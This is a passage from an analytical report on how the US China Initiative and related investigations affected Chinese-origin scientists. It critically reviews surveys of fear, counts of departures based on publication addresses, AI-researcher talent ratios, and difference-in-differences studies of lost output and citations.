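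Factors that affected all scientists alike, such as closed laboratories and cancelled flights, cannot explain these gaps, but anti-Asian hostility could contribute to them because most of the comparison group did not experience it. Among Lee and Li's 136 respondents who were Asian but not Chinese, 26% feared surveillance, compared with 9% of non-Asian scientists. A good part of the fear was therefore common to Asian scientists, but the share among Chinese-origin scientists was still about 25 points higher than among other Asians. Other Asian scientists were about as likely as non-Asians to limit contact with collaborators in China (14% and 13%). Only 36 of these other Asian scientists had such collaborators, so the result is suggestive at most, but it is what one would expect if investigations were driving the withdrawal.

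The comparison is less informative about leaving. Lee and Li asked foreign citizens whether FBI investigations or the China Initiative had affected their plans to stay, and 42% of the Chinese-origin scientists said yes, compared with 7% of the others. The others had little reason to change their plans because of the China Initiative, so the question was bound to produce a gap. It did not measure how many people in each group were thinking of leaving for any reason. In *Study finds racial profiling of scientists of Chinese descent* (Diverse: Issues in Higher Education), Lee said that talk of leaving came mostly from graduate students and postdocs on temporary visas.

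Lee and Li also collected written comments, some of which describe scientists changing their work in ways the percentages don't measure. A Chinese postdoc in engineering was avoiding "hot research topics" that might attract attention. A Chinese American physicist had avoided potentially sensitive subjects, and a computer scientist had cut back contact with collaborators in China because nobody could say what was allowed. Nobody knows how common these choices are. A scientist who switches to a safer topic still publishes, holds grants and lives in the United States, so most data would show no effect.

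### The Michigan survey and the problem of who answers

In July 2021 an association of Chinese professors at the University of Michigan polled its 370 members. Science (2021) reported that 64% of the 123 who replied felt unsafe and that 33% had considered not applying for US grants. Nearly a fifth said they had been investigated in connection with research in China, usually by university officers. About 42% thought the university would not defend them against a federal investigation. The Michigan team also surveyed four other universities, bringing the total to 295 responses.

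| | Xie and colleagues | Michigan team, five universities | Lee and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2021 to March 2022 | July to August 2021 | May to July 2021 |
| Respondents | 1,304 Chinese-origin faculty | 295 Asian or Chinese faculty | 658 Chinese-origin scientists, 782 others |
| Response rate | Unknown | 32% | 6.8% |
| Safety | 51% felt unsafe, 21% unsure | 59% felt unsafe, 12% unsure | 51% of Chinese-origin scientists feared surveillance |
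| Federal grants | 34% had considered avoiding them | 28% had considered avoiding them | 38% of Chinese-origin scientists had trouble getting funding because of their origin |
| Leaving | 61% had thought of it | 32% had thought of moving to Asia, 26% to Canada, Europe, Australia or New Zealand | 42% of Chinese-origin foreign citizens said investigations had affected their plans |

All three surveys used convenience samples, made up of whoever chose to reply, rather than random samples from a complete list with a high response rate. Lee and Li came closest to having a complete list, but more than 90% of the people they wrote to did not reply.

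The response rate limits how much nonrespondents could change a survey's result. If every Michigan professor who ignored the poll felt safe, the roughly 79 who felt unsafe would still be about 21% of the association's members, a troubling share for one university. The same assumption gives a minimum of about 2% of the people with Chinese surnames whom Lee and Li invited, which is too low to be very informative. Nobody can calculate a minimum for Xie and colleagues' survey because the number of people who received the invitation is unknown. The Michigan poll, the smallest of the three surveys, therefore gives the firmest minimum, although it covers a few campuses and the association's members may differ from Chinese-origin faculty who never joined.

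### Biases in both directions

Xie and colleagues warned that their results may exaggerate the harm, because people who felt that the China Initiative had affected them were more likely to take part, and participants knew the survey's purpose and may have given answers to suit it. The Forum's role makes both biases more likely. According to Asian American Scholar Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023), Xie and Lin chaired the group's data and research committee. Similarly, Lee (2021) wrote in *Open Letter from Dr. Jenny J. Lee* that she and the Committee of 100 had done the Lee and Li survey to provide empirical evidence on rising concerns about racial profiling. People who already share such a group's concerns are the most likely to open its emails, though none of this means that anyone altered the numbers.

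Xie and colleagues make two replies. They first compared their sample with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and judged it adequate overall. But engineers and computer scientists made up 35% of their respondents and only 18% of the comparable census group, while people aged 40 or under made up 30% of their respondents and 63% of the census group. The census group includes some postdocs and other staff outside the tenure track, so the true mismatch is probably smaller. Engineers and senior professors were among the most fearful respondents, so their overrepresentation raises the fear figures. Having too few young academics may lower the figure for leaving, because junior faculty thought about leaving more.

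Xie and colleagues also reply that all three surveys gave similar results. This makes gross errors less likely, but all three surveys involved a Chinese American organisation and relied on volunteers, so they could easily share the same bias. The results are also less alike than Xie and colleagues suggest. They compare feeling unsafe with fearing surveillance, and avoiding grants with having trouble winning them. Where the questions match, as on moving to Asia, the Michigan figure is about a third lower.

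Lee and Li argue that their own survey understates the chilling effect. Many recipients emailed Lee to ask whether the study was real, and some colleagues said that if they hadn't known her, they would have ignored it for fear of an FBI trap. One respondent admitted changing every answer about collaboration with China. The survey data lend the argument some support. About a third of the respondents with Chinese surnames did not state their ethnicity, compared with 18% of the others, which excluded them from the comparison. Some may have given up before reaching that question, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference between the two groups. Frightened people were probably missing from the data. But Lee and Li go too far in concluding that the problem is "much worse than reported", because contented people also had little reason to answer, and nobody knows which missing group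 was larger.

### Hostility during the pandemic

Respondents gave the two main reasons for feeling unsafe almost equally often, and one of them, anti-Asian violence, does not come from research-security policy. About 83% of the respondents to Xie and colleagues had been insulted outside work in the previous year. Their odds of having thought about leaving were two to three times as high as those of other respondents, even after the regression controlled for fears about research. But Xie and colleagues note that fear and feeling unwelcome still predicted thoughts of leaving after they controlled for insults, so hostility outside work can't be the whole explanation.

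The survey's tables support a better argument than the one the paper makes, which is that grant avoidance is a cleaner measure of the chilling effect than thoughts of leaving, because those also reflect how people outside the government treat scientists. Insults had no detectable link with avoiding federal grants, although the estimate is imprecise. Respondents who were afraid to conduct research had four times the odds of avoiding them. This is what one would expect if abuse from a stranger makes someone want to live elsewhere but does not affect whether applying for a grant feels dangerous. However, respondents answered all these questions in one sitting, and someone in a gloomy mood may report both more fear and more drastic plans without the fear having caused the plans.

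### From thoughts to acts

Stated plans sometimes predict behaviour. Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, who analysed the federal census of new PhD graduates, note that graduates' intentions to stay in the United States correlate strongly with how many stay. Professors' stated plans may be less predictive, because new graduates must decide where to live within months, while a tenured professor with a mortgage and children at school can consider leaving for 20 years without doing so. Xie and colleagues say that the number of scientists who have returned to China is very small relative to the whole population and that the vast majority prefer to stay, although their count of departures was rising.

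The survey researchers also can't go back and check what respondents did later, because they promised them anonymity, a sensible promise to make to people who feared investigation. *Data for "Caught in the Crossfire"* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) states that the raw answers are confidential and available only on request. Nobody can publicly match the respondents who considered avoiding grants with their later grant applications, so evidence of lost funding has to come from other kinds of study.

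### Surveys since the Initiative ended

No one appears to have repeated any of the three surveys since 2022, so it is unclear whether the fear faded after Olsen's announcement and whether the arrests of 2025 revived it.

Migration Policy Institute's *Amid Declining U.S. Enrollment, Many Chinese Students Cite Negative Experiences* (2025) reports the most prominent newer survey. In 2024, the research firm Multicultural Insights surveyed 1,252 graduate students from mainland China, mainly in science and engineering. The students answered during the Biden administration, before the visa threats of May 2025. Sixty per cent reported discrimination on campus and 68% off it, and some said they had been falsely accused of spying. They were split roughly evenly between staying and eventually returning to China, with slightly more in favour of staying.

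Among those planning to return, 41% gave family as the main reason, 23% mentioned economic prospects in China and 21% cited discrimination. Yet students who reported discrimination on campus were 4.6 times as likely to plan to return. These findings are hard to reconcile unless discrimination weakens students' attachment to the United States without their counting it as a reason, or students who already plan to return notice and remember slights more. Multicultural Insights (2024) also found that only children and students who relied on Chinese media were more inclined to return, and research-security policy can do little about either factor.

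Kim calls the even split "a striking reversal" from 2005 to 2015, when 87% of Chinese PhD graduates planned to stay in the United States. The two figures come from different groups and different questions. The 87% covers people finishing doctorates, while the 2024 survey covers graduate students more broadly and includes plans to go home in the distant future. Two-thirds of the students who planned to return intended to apply for permission to work in the United States first.

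In surveys from 2025 onwards, researchers also have to separate any chilling effect from the effect of cuts to research funding. In *Before the Exodus*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists, not only those of Chinese origin, shortly after the government began cutting and freezing research grants in early 2025. The share who said they were likely to stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. If the survey had covered only Chinese-origin researchers, the drop would have looked like strong evidence of a new chilling effect, even though much of it came from budget cuts that affected everyone.

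### AI researchers in industry

No published survey appears to have asked Chinese-origin staff at AI companies about fear of investigation. Xie and colleagues excluded respondents who worked in industry, Lee and Li drew their sample from universities, and the 2024 survey covered students. The roughly 450 engineers and computer scientists who answered Xie and colleagues' survey presumably included university AI researchers, but the published results group them with other engineers, such as civil engineers.

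Two older surveys did cover AI specialists, but they asked about migration in general. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) asked 524 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences where they might move and why. CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* asked recent graduates of American AI doctoral programmes, born in 43 countries, about visas and plans to leave. Both surveys predate the recent growth of China's AI industry, which, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), now exerts a stronger pull on researchers who have gone abroad.

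Computer scientists and engineers were among the most frightened academics in the university survey, which is a reason to expect some fear in AI companies, but the results can't be used to estimate what share of company researchers are afraid. Company researchers seldom depend on federal grants, so the survey's clearest sign of a chilling effect has no direct equivalent among them. A worried engineer might instead turn down a transfer to a sensitive team or not request access to an unreleased model, and no survey has yet measured either behavior.

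## Counts of who left and who stayed

Sixty-one per cent of the professors in the largest survey had thought of leaving the United States, but far fewer left. Researchers have no register of departing scientists, so most counts rely on the addresses authors list on their papers. A scientist whose papers list a Boston address until 2018 and a Beijing address from 2019 has presumably moved.

### How an address becomes a departure

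Xie and colleagues built the best-known series in this way, alongside their survey. They searched Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers running to December 2021, for every author with one of 832 common Chinese surnames. This gave about 28 million people worldwide. They then dropped anyone with a gap of more than five years between papers, because the database had probably merged two people into one record. Mapping software assigned each institution to a country.

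In the count of moves to China, a scientist has left if their first paper has a US address and a later one has a Chinese address but no US address. The year of departure is the year of the first paper after the last one with a US address. If a chemist publishes from Ohio State until 2017, lists both Ohio State and Nanjing University in 2018, and lists only Nanjing in 2020, the series records a departure in 2020, even if the chemist moved in 2018.

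The method cannot detect a researcher who joins a company and stops publishing, whether in the United States or China. It also misses people who published first in China, took a doctorate or a temporary post in the United States and then went back. Xie and colleagues point out that it may miss women who took a husband's surname. The surname list also picks up Americans of Chinese descent and scientists from Taiwan, for whom a move to mainland China is not a return.

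Shared names are a harder problem. Many scientists are called Wei Zhang, and if the database merges one in Texas with another in Wuhan, it records a departure that never happened. The five-year rule catches only some of these errors, and they may be more common in later years simply because China publishes more papers.

Dual posts bias the count of departures, and the China Initiative may have made the bias worse. Many scientists used to list an American and a Chinese address on the same paper, and after 2018 they had a reason to drop one. A scientist who already lived in Shanghai and gave up a courtesy title in California would look like a new departure, while one who lived in California and gave up a Shanghai title would not appear in the series at all.

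### Did departures speed up after 2018?

The final version of the series covers moves to every country. According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, it includes 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. The centre also reports that departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative, though that increase alone does not show how much the policy contributed.

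Chemistry World quotes the paper's supplement as describing an "accelerated departure rate (75% higher) in the last three years", without specifying what the rate was higher than. The figure is consistent with a comparison of average annual departures, which were about 1,400 in 2010–18 and about 2,450 in 2019–21. But such a comparison can show a large increase even when growth hasn't accelerated. If departures had grown by the same 10.2% every year from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, the last three years would still have averaged 74% more than the first nine.

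The preprint of the same paper gives yearly figures for moves from the United States to China, which allow a better check. Adding up its four fields in three-year blocks gives this:

| Years | Moves to China | Change from previous block |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–09 | 709 | |
| 2010–12 | 1,289 | +580 (82%) |
| 2013–15 | 1,995 | +706 (55%) |
| 2016–18 | 2,851 | +856 (43%) |
| 2019–21 | 3,878 | +1,027 (36%) |

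The rise began long before 2018 and shows no obvious break after it. Growth slowed in percentage terms, while in absolute terms each block added somewhat more than the one before, as had happened all along. Xie and colleagues write that the trend "picked up speed" after 2018, and moves did rise from 1,215 in 2020 to 1,490 in 2021. But 2021 is the last year in the database and therefore the least reliable. Someone whose papers that year all had a Chinese address may have published from the United States again in 2022, which the database would not show.

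This does not rule out an effect from the Initiative. China restricted entry from March 2020 and did not fully reopen its borders until 2023, so we would expect fewer people to have moved there in those years. The trend continued anyway, so the Initiative may well have pushed some scientists to leave.

Trends also differed by field. Moves by life scientists grew by about 15% a year between 2010 and 2018, but by only 7% a year from then until 2021. Pressure from NIH would be expected to speed up departures, and experienced life scientists did leave faster after 2019; the slowdown was among junior ones. Senior scientists are the most likely to hold the grants that NIH was asking about, so this pattern looks more like a response to the inquiries than anything in the totals does. Annual growth in moves by engineers and computer scientists, the group that includes AI researchers, rose slightly,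 from about 12% to 15%.

These figures are all counts of people, not rates, so some of the increase may reflect growth in the number of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States rather than a higher chance of each one leaving. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon 2026) cites National Science Foundation figures that avoid this problem. Between 85% and 95% of Chinese science and engineering PhDs who graduated between the early 2000s and the late 2010s were still in the country at least five years later. Of the 2017–19 graduates, 83% were still there in 2023. The proportion leaving rose from roughly one in ten to one in six. That is a real change, but these graduates began their careers during the pandemic as well as the Initiative.

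### Counting from the Chinese side

Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a 2026 brief, summarises a working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou that counts scientists arriving in China. They examined more than 600,000 papers by 1.2 million scholars, published between 2003 and 2022 in highly selective journals of chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science. They define a returnee as a scientist with a Chinese name whose address changes from overseas to China. The yearly number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 scientists returned in total, more than half of them from the United States.

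This series overlaps with that of Xie and colleagues, but each includes people the other leaves out. Xie and colleagues count departures from the United States, so they include a biologist who leaves Yale for Toronto but not one who leaves Oxford for Beijing. Ru's team counts arrivals in China, so it does the reverse. It also counts as a returnee a physicist who first published from Wuhan, spent six years at Stanford and went back, whereas Xie and colleagues exclude that person because the first paper came from China.

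The choice of journals matters even more. Ru's team can detect a move only if the scientist publishes in an elite journal both before and after it, while Xie and colleagues used a far broader database. This probably explains why Ru's team found only 1,409 arrivals from the whole world in 2022, while Xie and colleagues' figures imply about 1,750 moves from the United States alone in 2021 (67% of 2,621).

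The 45-fold rise since 2004 exaggerates the growth in migration. The data start in 2003, so a scientist who returned in 2004 was counted only if they published abroad in 2003 and in China in 2004. The share of papers in these journals with a China-based author also rose from about 4% to 27%, so a scientist who returned in 2020 was much more likely to publish in one of these journals afterwards, and be counted, than one who returned in 2005.

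Both series nevertheless suggest that return was well under way before the Justice Department launched its programme. *Creating and Connecting US and China Science* estimates that Chinese-born researchers who had worked in the United States and gone back contributed to 38% of papers with a Chinese address in 2018. Looser definitions of a returnee give much larger counts. The Hangzhou government (2026) cites an Education Ministry figure of 535,600 returnees in 2025, but this includes everyone who came back from studying abroad, even those with a one-year master's degree in business.

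### Departures since 2022

Counts for the most recent years come mainly from the press. Times Higher Education's *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025) cites CNN's count of at least 85 scientists who had left American posts for full-time jobs in China since the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025, and a Washington Post figure of about 850 departures since 2011. Kim gives a figure of 50 tenure-track scholars for the first half of 2025. The magazine's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports more than a dozen very high-profile moves in 2026 as of September.

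These numbers are far smaller than the 2,621 departures in a single year because journalists count people whose moves make news, and most of those who leave are unknown outside their field. Journalists' tallies also tend to grow when reporters become interested in the subject, so they are much more useful for identifying who left than for judging whether more people are leaving.

The evidence on new graduates is better, but it covers only physics and does not separate Chinese graduates from other non-citizens. *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (Zhang, 2026) reports American Institute of Physics figures on where new PhDs were in the winter after graduating. Of the non-citizens who graduated in 2024–25, 29% had left the country, nearly double the previous year's share and the highest in about 30 years of data. Among US citizens, the share was 12% or 13%, up from 9% a year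 earlier and 5% the year before that.

The citizens are a useful comparison group because they need no visa and most have little reason to fear an investigation over China. Their departures probably have more to do with cuts to research funding. The share of non-citizens leaving rose by about 14 percentage points in a year, compared with three or four for citizens, and visa policy and perhaps fear could explain much of the difference. Dan Gross, an economist at Duke University, told Zhang that the rate had come close to this level before and that it would take another year or two of data to be sure.

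### Push and pull

Fear of investigation pushes scientists out of the United States, but China has also been recruiting them through programmes introduced from 2006 onwards, including Thousand Talents in 2008 and a version for younger scientists in 2011. Egypt Independent describes an advertisement from Wuhan University that offered to match national grants of up to 3 million yuan (over $400,000), with the largest research funds for people in robotics, AI or network security.

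The destinations suggest that China's pull accounts for much of the rise. Based on the Stanford centre's percentages and totals, moves to mainland China and Hong Kong roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, from about 430 to 1,750 a year, while moves to all other countries less than doubled, from about 470 to 870. Scientists who only wanted to get away from the FBI could have gone to Canada or Britain. But people who are pushed out often go where they have family and a job offer, so a push can also send them to China.

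Rising prosperity in China probably explains only a small part of the increase. *Catch-Up and Come Home* (Varga, Kollányi and Wachs, 2026) followed more than 270,000 software developers who had moved abroad, using the locations on their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It compared people who had made the same move, such as from India to the United States, in different years. Developers were more likely to return when incomes at home had caught up faster since they left. But by its estimate, even doubling income at home relative to the destination would raise the yearly chance of return by only about a quarter. The authors think that errors in their data make the estimate too low, and professors may care more about laboratories than about average incomes. Still, the effect would have to be much larger to quadruple the number of returning scientists.

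Some of the pressure to leave also predates the China Initiative. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that Silicon Valley often pays two or three times what Chinese technology companies offer. But she said many Chinese employees run into a "bamboo ceiling", the barriers to promotion that Asians face in American workplaces.

The pull of China and the growing number of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States probably explain most of the rise in departures up to 2018. Many scientists said they were afraid, and departures kept rising through the border closures, so the China Initiative probably added to the rise after 2018, but these series cannot measure by how much.

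Researchers also disagree about how much the United States loses from these departures. In *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) take what they call a contrarian view and argue that losing senior scientists to China may do less damage than many people imagine. Ru's team found some support for both sides. Between 2003 and 2022, the stronger half of US-based Chinese scientists became about three percentage points more likely to return relative to the weaker half, almost entirely because of chemists. Chemists who returned later outperformed similar colleagues who had stayed, but returning life scientists fell behind theirs.

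### One hundred AI researchers

More AI researchers seem to have stayed than headlines about an exodus suggest. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, had drawn the sample for a study of where top researchers come from. In the sample, 100 researchers had a first degree from China, which the study used as a proxy for origin, and were at US institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

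Sheehan and Zhuang looked up each person's current job instead of waiting for a new paper, so they could follow people into industry. Of the 87 people, 41 worked for American companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs. A count based on the addresses listed on papers would have missed many of those in companies.

Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. If the 100 were a random sample of all such researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the share who went to China would be about 6% to 17%. At a constant yearly rate, a 10% loss over six years means that about 1.7% of those remaining left for China each year (0.983⁶ ≈ 0.90). The confidence interval corresponds to yearly rates of 0.9% to 3.1%.

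Sheehan and Zhuang compare the 87% with the historical rate, which is around 90% for Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a PhD and stayed long term. The interval around 87% runs from 79% to 92%, so the sample provides no evidence that AI researchers left unusually fast. A considerable increase is still possible, because the share leaving could be as high as 21%, about twice the historical 10%. The two groups also differ, because the historical rate starts from graduation, when many people decide where to live, while some of the 100 were already established in American jobs by 2019 and had less reason to move.

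MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the original analysis of the 2019 conference, found that 88% of the Chinese researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States had stayed and 10% had gone back. That 88% reflects departures up to 2019, while the later figure of 87% reflects further departures among people who were still there, so the two are not directly comparable despite being nearly equal. If both rates applied to the same group, only about 77% would be left by 2025.

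MacroPolo also classified institutions by where they were headquartered, so someone at an American company's laboratory in Beijing could count as working at a US institution. If Sheehan and Zhuang kept this rule, a researcher could have moved back to China and still be among the 87.

The sample does not identify people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and they may publish little at academic conferences.

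### The weight of those who went

The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior roles at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his first degree at Tsinghua University and his PhD at Carnegie Mellon, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers. In 2023 he went back and founded Moonshot AI, which has raised more than a billion dollars. Its Kimi models are free to download, and many American start-ups now build on them. In the 87% retention rate, Yang is one person in a hundred, though his departure probably mattered more than most of the others put together.

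Song-Chun Zhu was a more senior loss. Xie and colleagues report that he announced his departure from the University of California, Los Angeles, where he directed a centre for computer vision and learning, and later became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article that circulated widely on Chinese social media jokingly thanked Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending him home, but it is poor evidence of his motives because it was not his own account.

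Johnston and Zegart's *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* examines researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Eighty of them had been affiliated with a US institution at some point. These 80 were the most cited group in the study, and most are now in China. Of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States, most had returned. These results do not necessarily contradict the Carnegie findings, because a sample drawn from a Chinese company will mostly include people who live in China. The study can show how much returnees contribute to DeepSeek, but not what share of Chinese researchers in America go home.

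### What "30 to 1" compares

In October 2026 the New York Times published a ratio that seemed to favour the United States. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey, according to the reprint in The Straits Times, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) was more specific, describing the one as a researcher who had moved from the United States to China. A reader could easily take the ratio to mean that 30 Chinese researchers arrive in America for each one who goes home.

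The 30-to-one ratio comes from Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang repeated MacroPolo's study with more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. They spell out the comparison when they give the 2022 figure, which was 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China. Origin again means the country of the first degree, so the ratio means 30 people who earned that degree in China and now work in the United States for every one who earned it in the United States and now works in China.

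Both sides of the ratio count people who were in a place in 2025, regardless of when they arrived. Returnees like Yang are on neither side, because someone with a first degree from Tsinghua who works in Beijing counts as a Chinese researcher in China. The ratio therefore doesn't show how many people returned, although the 30 would be larger if every returnee since 2018 had stayed in America. A Chinese citizen who took a bachelor's degree in Michigan and went home would count as American talent in China.

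The fall in the ratio from 46 to 1 in 2022 to 30 to 1 in 2025 is weak evidence. About 57% of the 2025 authors had a first degree from China, and 31% of those, or roughly 1,800 people, worked outside China. Even if all of them were in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean only about 60 US-origin researchers in China. The 2022 sample was much smaller, so its ratio must rest on a handful of such researchers, and a few more or fewer would have changed it a lot.

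Carnegie states that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025. That figure roughly equals the difference between the 34% of the sample who worked in the country and the 13% who took their first degrees there, so it reflects moves made over many years, not just in 2025.

### Are fewer coming in the first place?

The three rounds of the conference study are more informative about people who never left China. MacroPolo ran the first two and Carnegie the third. Many figures cited with later dates come from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which describes the December 2022 conference.

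| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, share working there | 34% | 57% | 69% |

The 2022 figures are ranges because Sheehan and Zhuang's numbers differ slightly from those in the later Carnegie study. A separate website, also called *The Global AI Talent Tracker* and self-described as version 3.0, puts the share of top China-educated researchers who stay in China at 11%. This is hard to reconcile with the table, and 11% is also the share of all authors who worked in China in 2019.

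The figure in the last row of the table has doubled in six years, the main sign that America is attracting a smaller share of Chinese talent. Ma and Yang suggest that jobs in China's AI industry have become easier to find, while tighter visa rules have made it harder for Chinese graduate students to enter the United States. Ma called the shift both a push and a pull, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

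But a smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer people. Authors with a Chinese first degree who worked outside China made up about 19% of the conference's authors in 2019, 20% in 2022 and 18% in 2025, calculated by multiplying the table's rows. Over the same period, the number of accepted papers rose from 1,428 to 5,823, so the number of these researchers abroad has probably grown several-fold. Among authors working in the United States, the share with Chinese first degrees rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Most of the change in the table comes from the growth of research inside China, and much of that growth would have happened regardless of what the FBI did.

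These figures also lag behind policy. Chinese enrolment at American universities has fallen since its peak in 2019, but many of the people who published at NeurIPS in 2025 chose where to study years earlier. A student who turned down an American doctorate in 2025 because of the visa threats that spring may not publish there until near the end of the decade.

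## Studies comparing exposed and unexposed scientists

Counts of departures cannot separate fear of investigation from the pull of China. Several research teams have tried to do so, mostly with difference-in-differences.

### How the method works

Suppose that scientists with co-authors in China published an average of 6.0 papers a year before the NIH inquiries and 5.4 afterwards. Shrinking budgets could have caused the drop as easily as fear. But scientists whose foreign co-authors were all in Europe faced the same budgets and much less suspicion, so their output indicates what would have happened anyway. With invented figures:

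| Papers per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors in China | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| Co-authors in Europe only | 4.0 | 3.8 | −0.2 |

Annual output fell by 0.6 papers in the exposed group and by 0.2 in the comparison group, so the estimated effect of the inquiries is a loss of 0.4 papers a year. The exposed group's higher output does not bias this estimate, because the method compares each group with its own past output.

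The estimate is right only if the exposed group would also have lost 0.2 papers without any inquiries, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the two groups' output followed similar trends in earlier years. Similar trends make the assumption more plausible but don't rule out another event that affected only one group at the same time as the inquiries.

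The estimate also depends on whether the two groups are assumed to change by the same number of papers or by the same percentage. The comparison group's loss of 0.2 papers is 5% of its output. If the exposed scientists would also have lost 5%, they would have ended at 5.7 papers instead of 5.8, and the estimated effect would be 0.3 papers instead of 0.4. Most studies of scientists' output compare percentage changes, which is sensible when one group starts out publishing much more than the other.

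### Life scientists with Chinese co-authors

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, applied the method to about 113,000 life scientists in the United States who had each led at least two biomedical papers between 2010 and 2014. In those years, 35,140 of them had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution. The other 78,086 also had foreign co-authors, but none in China up to 2018. NIH sent its letter to universities in August 2018, so Jia and colleagues treated 2019 as the first year the letter could have had an effect, and followed both groups' papers to 2021.

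The exposed scientists published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers than the comparison group's record would predict, and citations to those papers fell by 10.1%. Before 2019 the two groups had followed similar trends. Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether citations fell because the papers were weaker or because other researchers had become reluctant to cite them.

The estimated 10.1% fall depends quite heavily on statistical adjustment. Before the inquiries, the exposed scientists' papers had more than three times as many citations as the comparison group's, and highly productive scientists seem to have done less well after 2018 whoever they worked with. The estimated fall is nearly twice as large without adjustment for earlier output and ethnicity. The adjustment is reasonable, but if it is incomplete, some of the 10.1% fall is unrelated to NIH.

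The pandemic is a more serious problem. China kept its borders closed for far longer than Europe did, so scientists with Chinese partners would have suffered more than those with European partners even without NIH's letters. Jia and colleagues reply that the decline began in 2019. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they count citations by the year the cited paper appeared, and a 2019 paper would have collected most of its citations in 2020 or later.

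They also point out that the decline was larger in fields with more NIH funding and in fields with more US–China collaboration. Pandemic border closures would also have hit collaborative fields hardest, so only the NIH pattern is evidence against the pandemic as the explanation. That pattern is the weaker of the two, since a field one standard deviation higher in NIH funding had a decline about 2.7 percentage points larger, compared with 6 points for collaboration.

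Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* summarises an earlier version of the study, which used data to 2020 and found a 7.1% fall in citations. The estimated fall grew after the team added data for 2021 and updated the database. The increase could reflect a gradual decline in joint projects, but it could also reflect the pandemic.

Only 28.5% of the exposed scientists had Asian surnames. The study therefore mostly measures what happened to people who had worked with China, and its 10% figure is not an estimate of the loss among Chinese-origin scientists. Overall, citations fell about equally for Asian and non-Asian scientists with Chinese co-authors. But citations to papers with NIH funding fell about 14% for Asian scientists and 8% for the others, and citations to papers with Chinese funding fell about 30% and 12%. Some of the Chinese-funded work may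 have involved the undisclosed money that NIH was looking for, and some was presumably lawful.

In the paper's tables, Asian life scientists without Chinese co-authors gained roughly 10% in citations relative to non-Asian scientists without such co-authors. This fits poorly with the idea that fear spread to all Asian life scientists. However, the category includes people of Indian, Korean and Japanese descent, so the average could hide a fall among Chinese-origin scientists.

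The decline appeared at most universities and was no worse at those with publicly reported investigations. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect spread widely, but the same pattern could appear if something other than the investigations had caused the decline.

The researchers also interviewed 12 scientists, about half of them of Chinese heritage. NIH had suspended funding for two of them for several years, and one of the two had nearly closed their laboratory. Others who had not been investigated said they could technically keep working with China while using federal money, but that any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny, so they felt they had to choose between the two. Several had relied on Chinese partners for equipment or for recruiting students and postdocs, and some had moved to new topics. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these experiences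 were, but they explain how a scientist who has broken no rule could produce less influential work.

### Students and researchers with Chinese names

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) defines exposure by scientists' names, which are a closer proxy for Chinese origin than co-authorship is. The version revised in May 2025 measures effects from 2016, when Donald Trump's first presidential campaign made hostility to China a prominent theme, to 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain the results.

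One study used CVs from ORCID, a website where academics list their education and jobs, to identify 129,223 people worldwide who had started science or engineering doctorates since 2008. From 2016, students with Chinese names became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose a university in the US, relative to other students, a fall of about 15% from an average of 24%. Among 50,890 graduates of universities in the US, those with Chinese names became 3.6 percentage points less likely to take their first job there, a fall of 4% from an average of 85%.

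The effects on enrolment and on staying are almost identical in percentage points, although the enrolment effect looks much bigger as a relative percentage. About 15% of graduates normally left, so the 4% drop in staying, equal to 3.6 percentage points, means that roughly a quarter more of them left.

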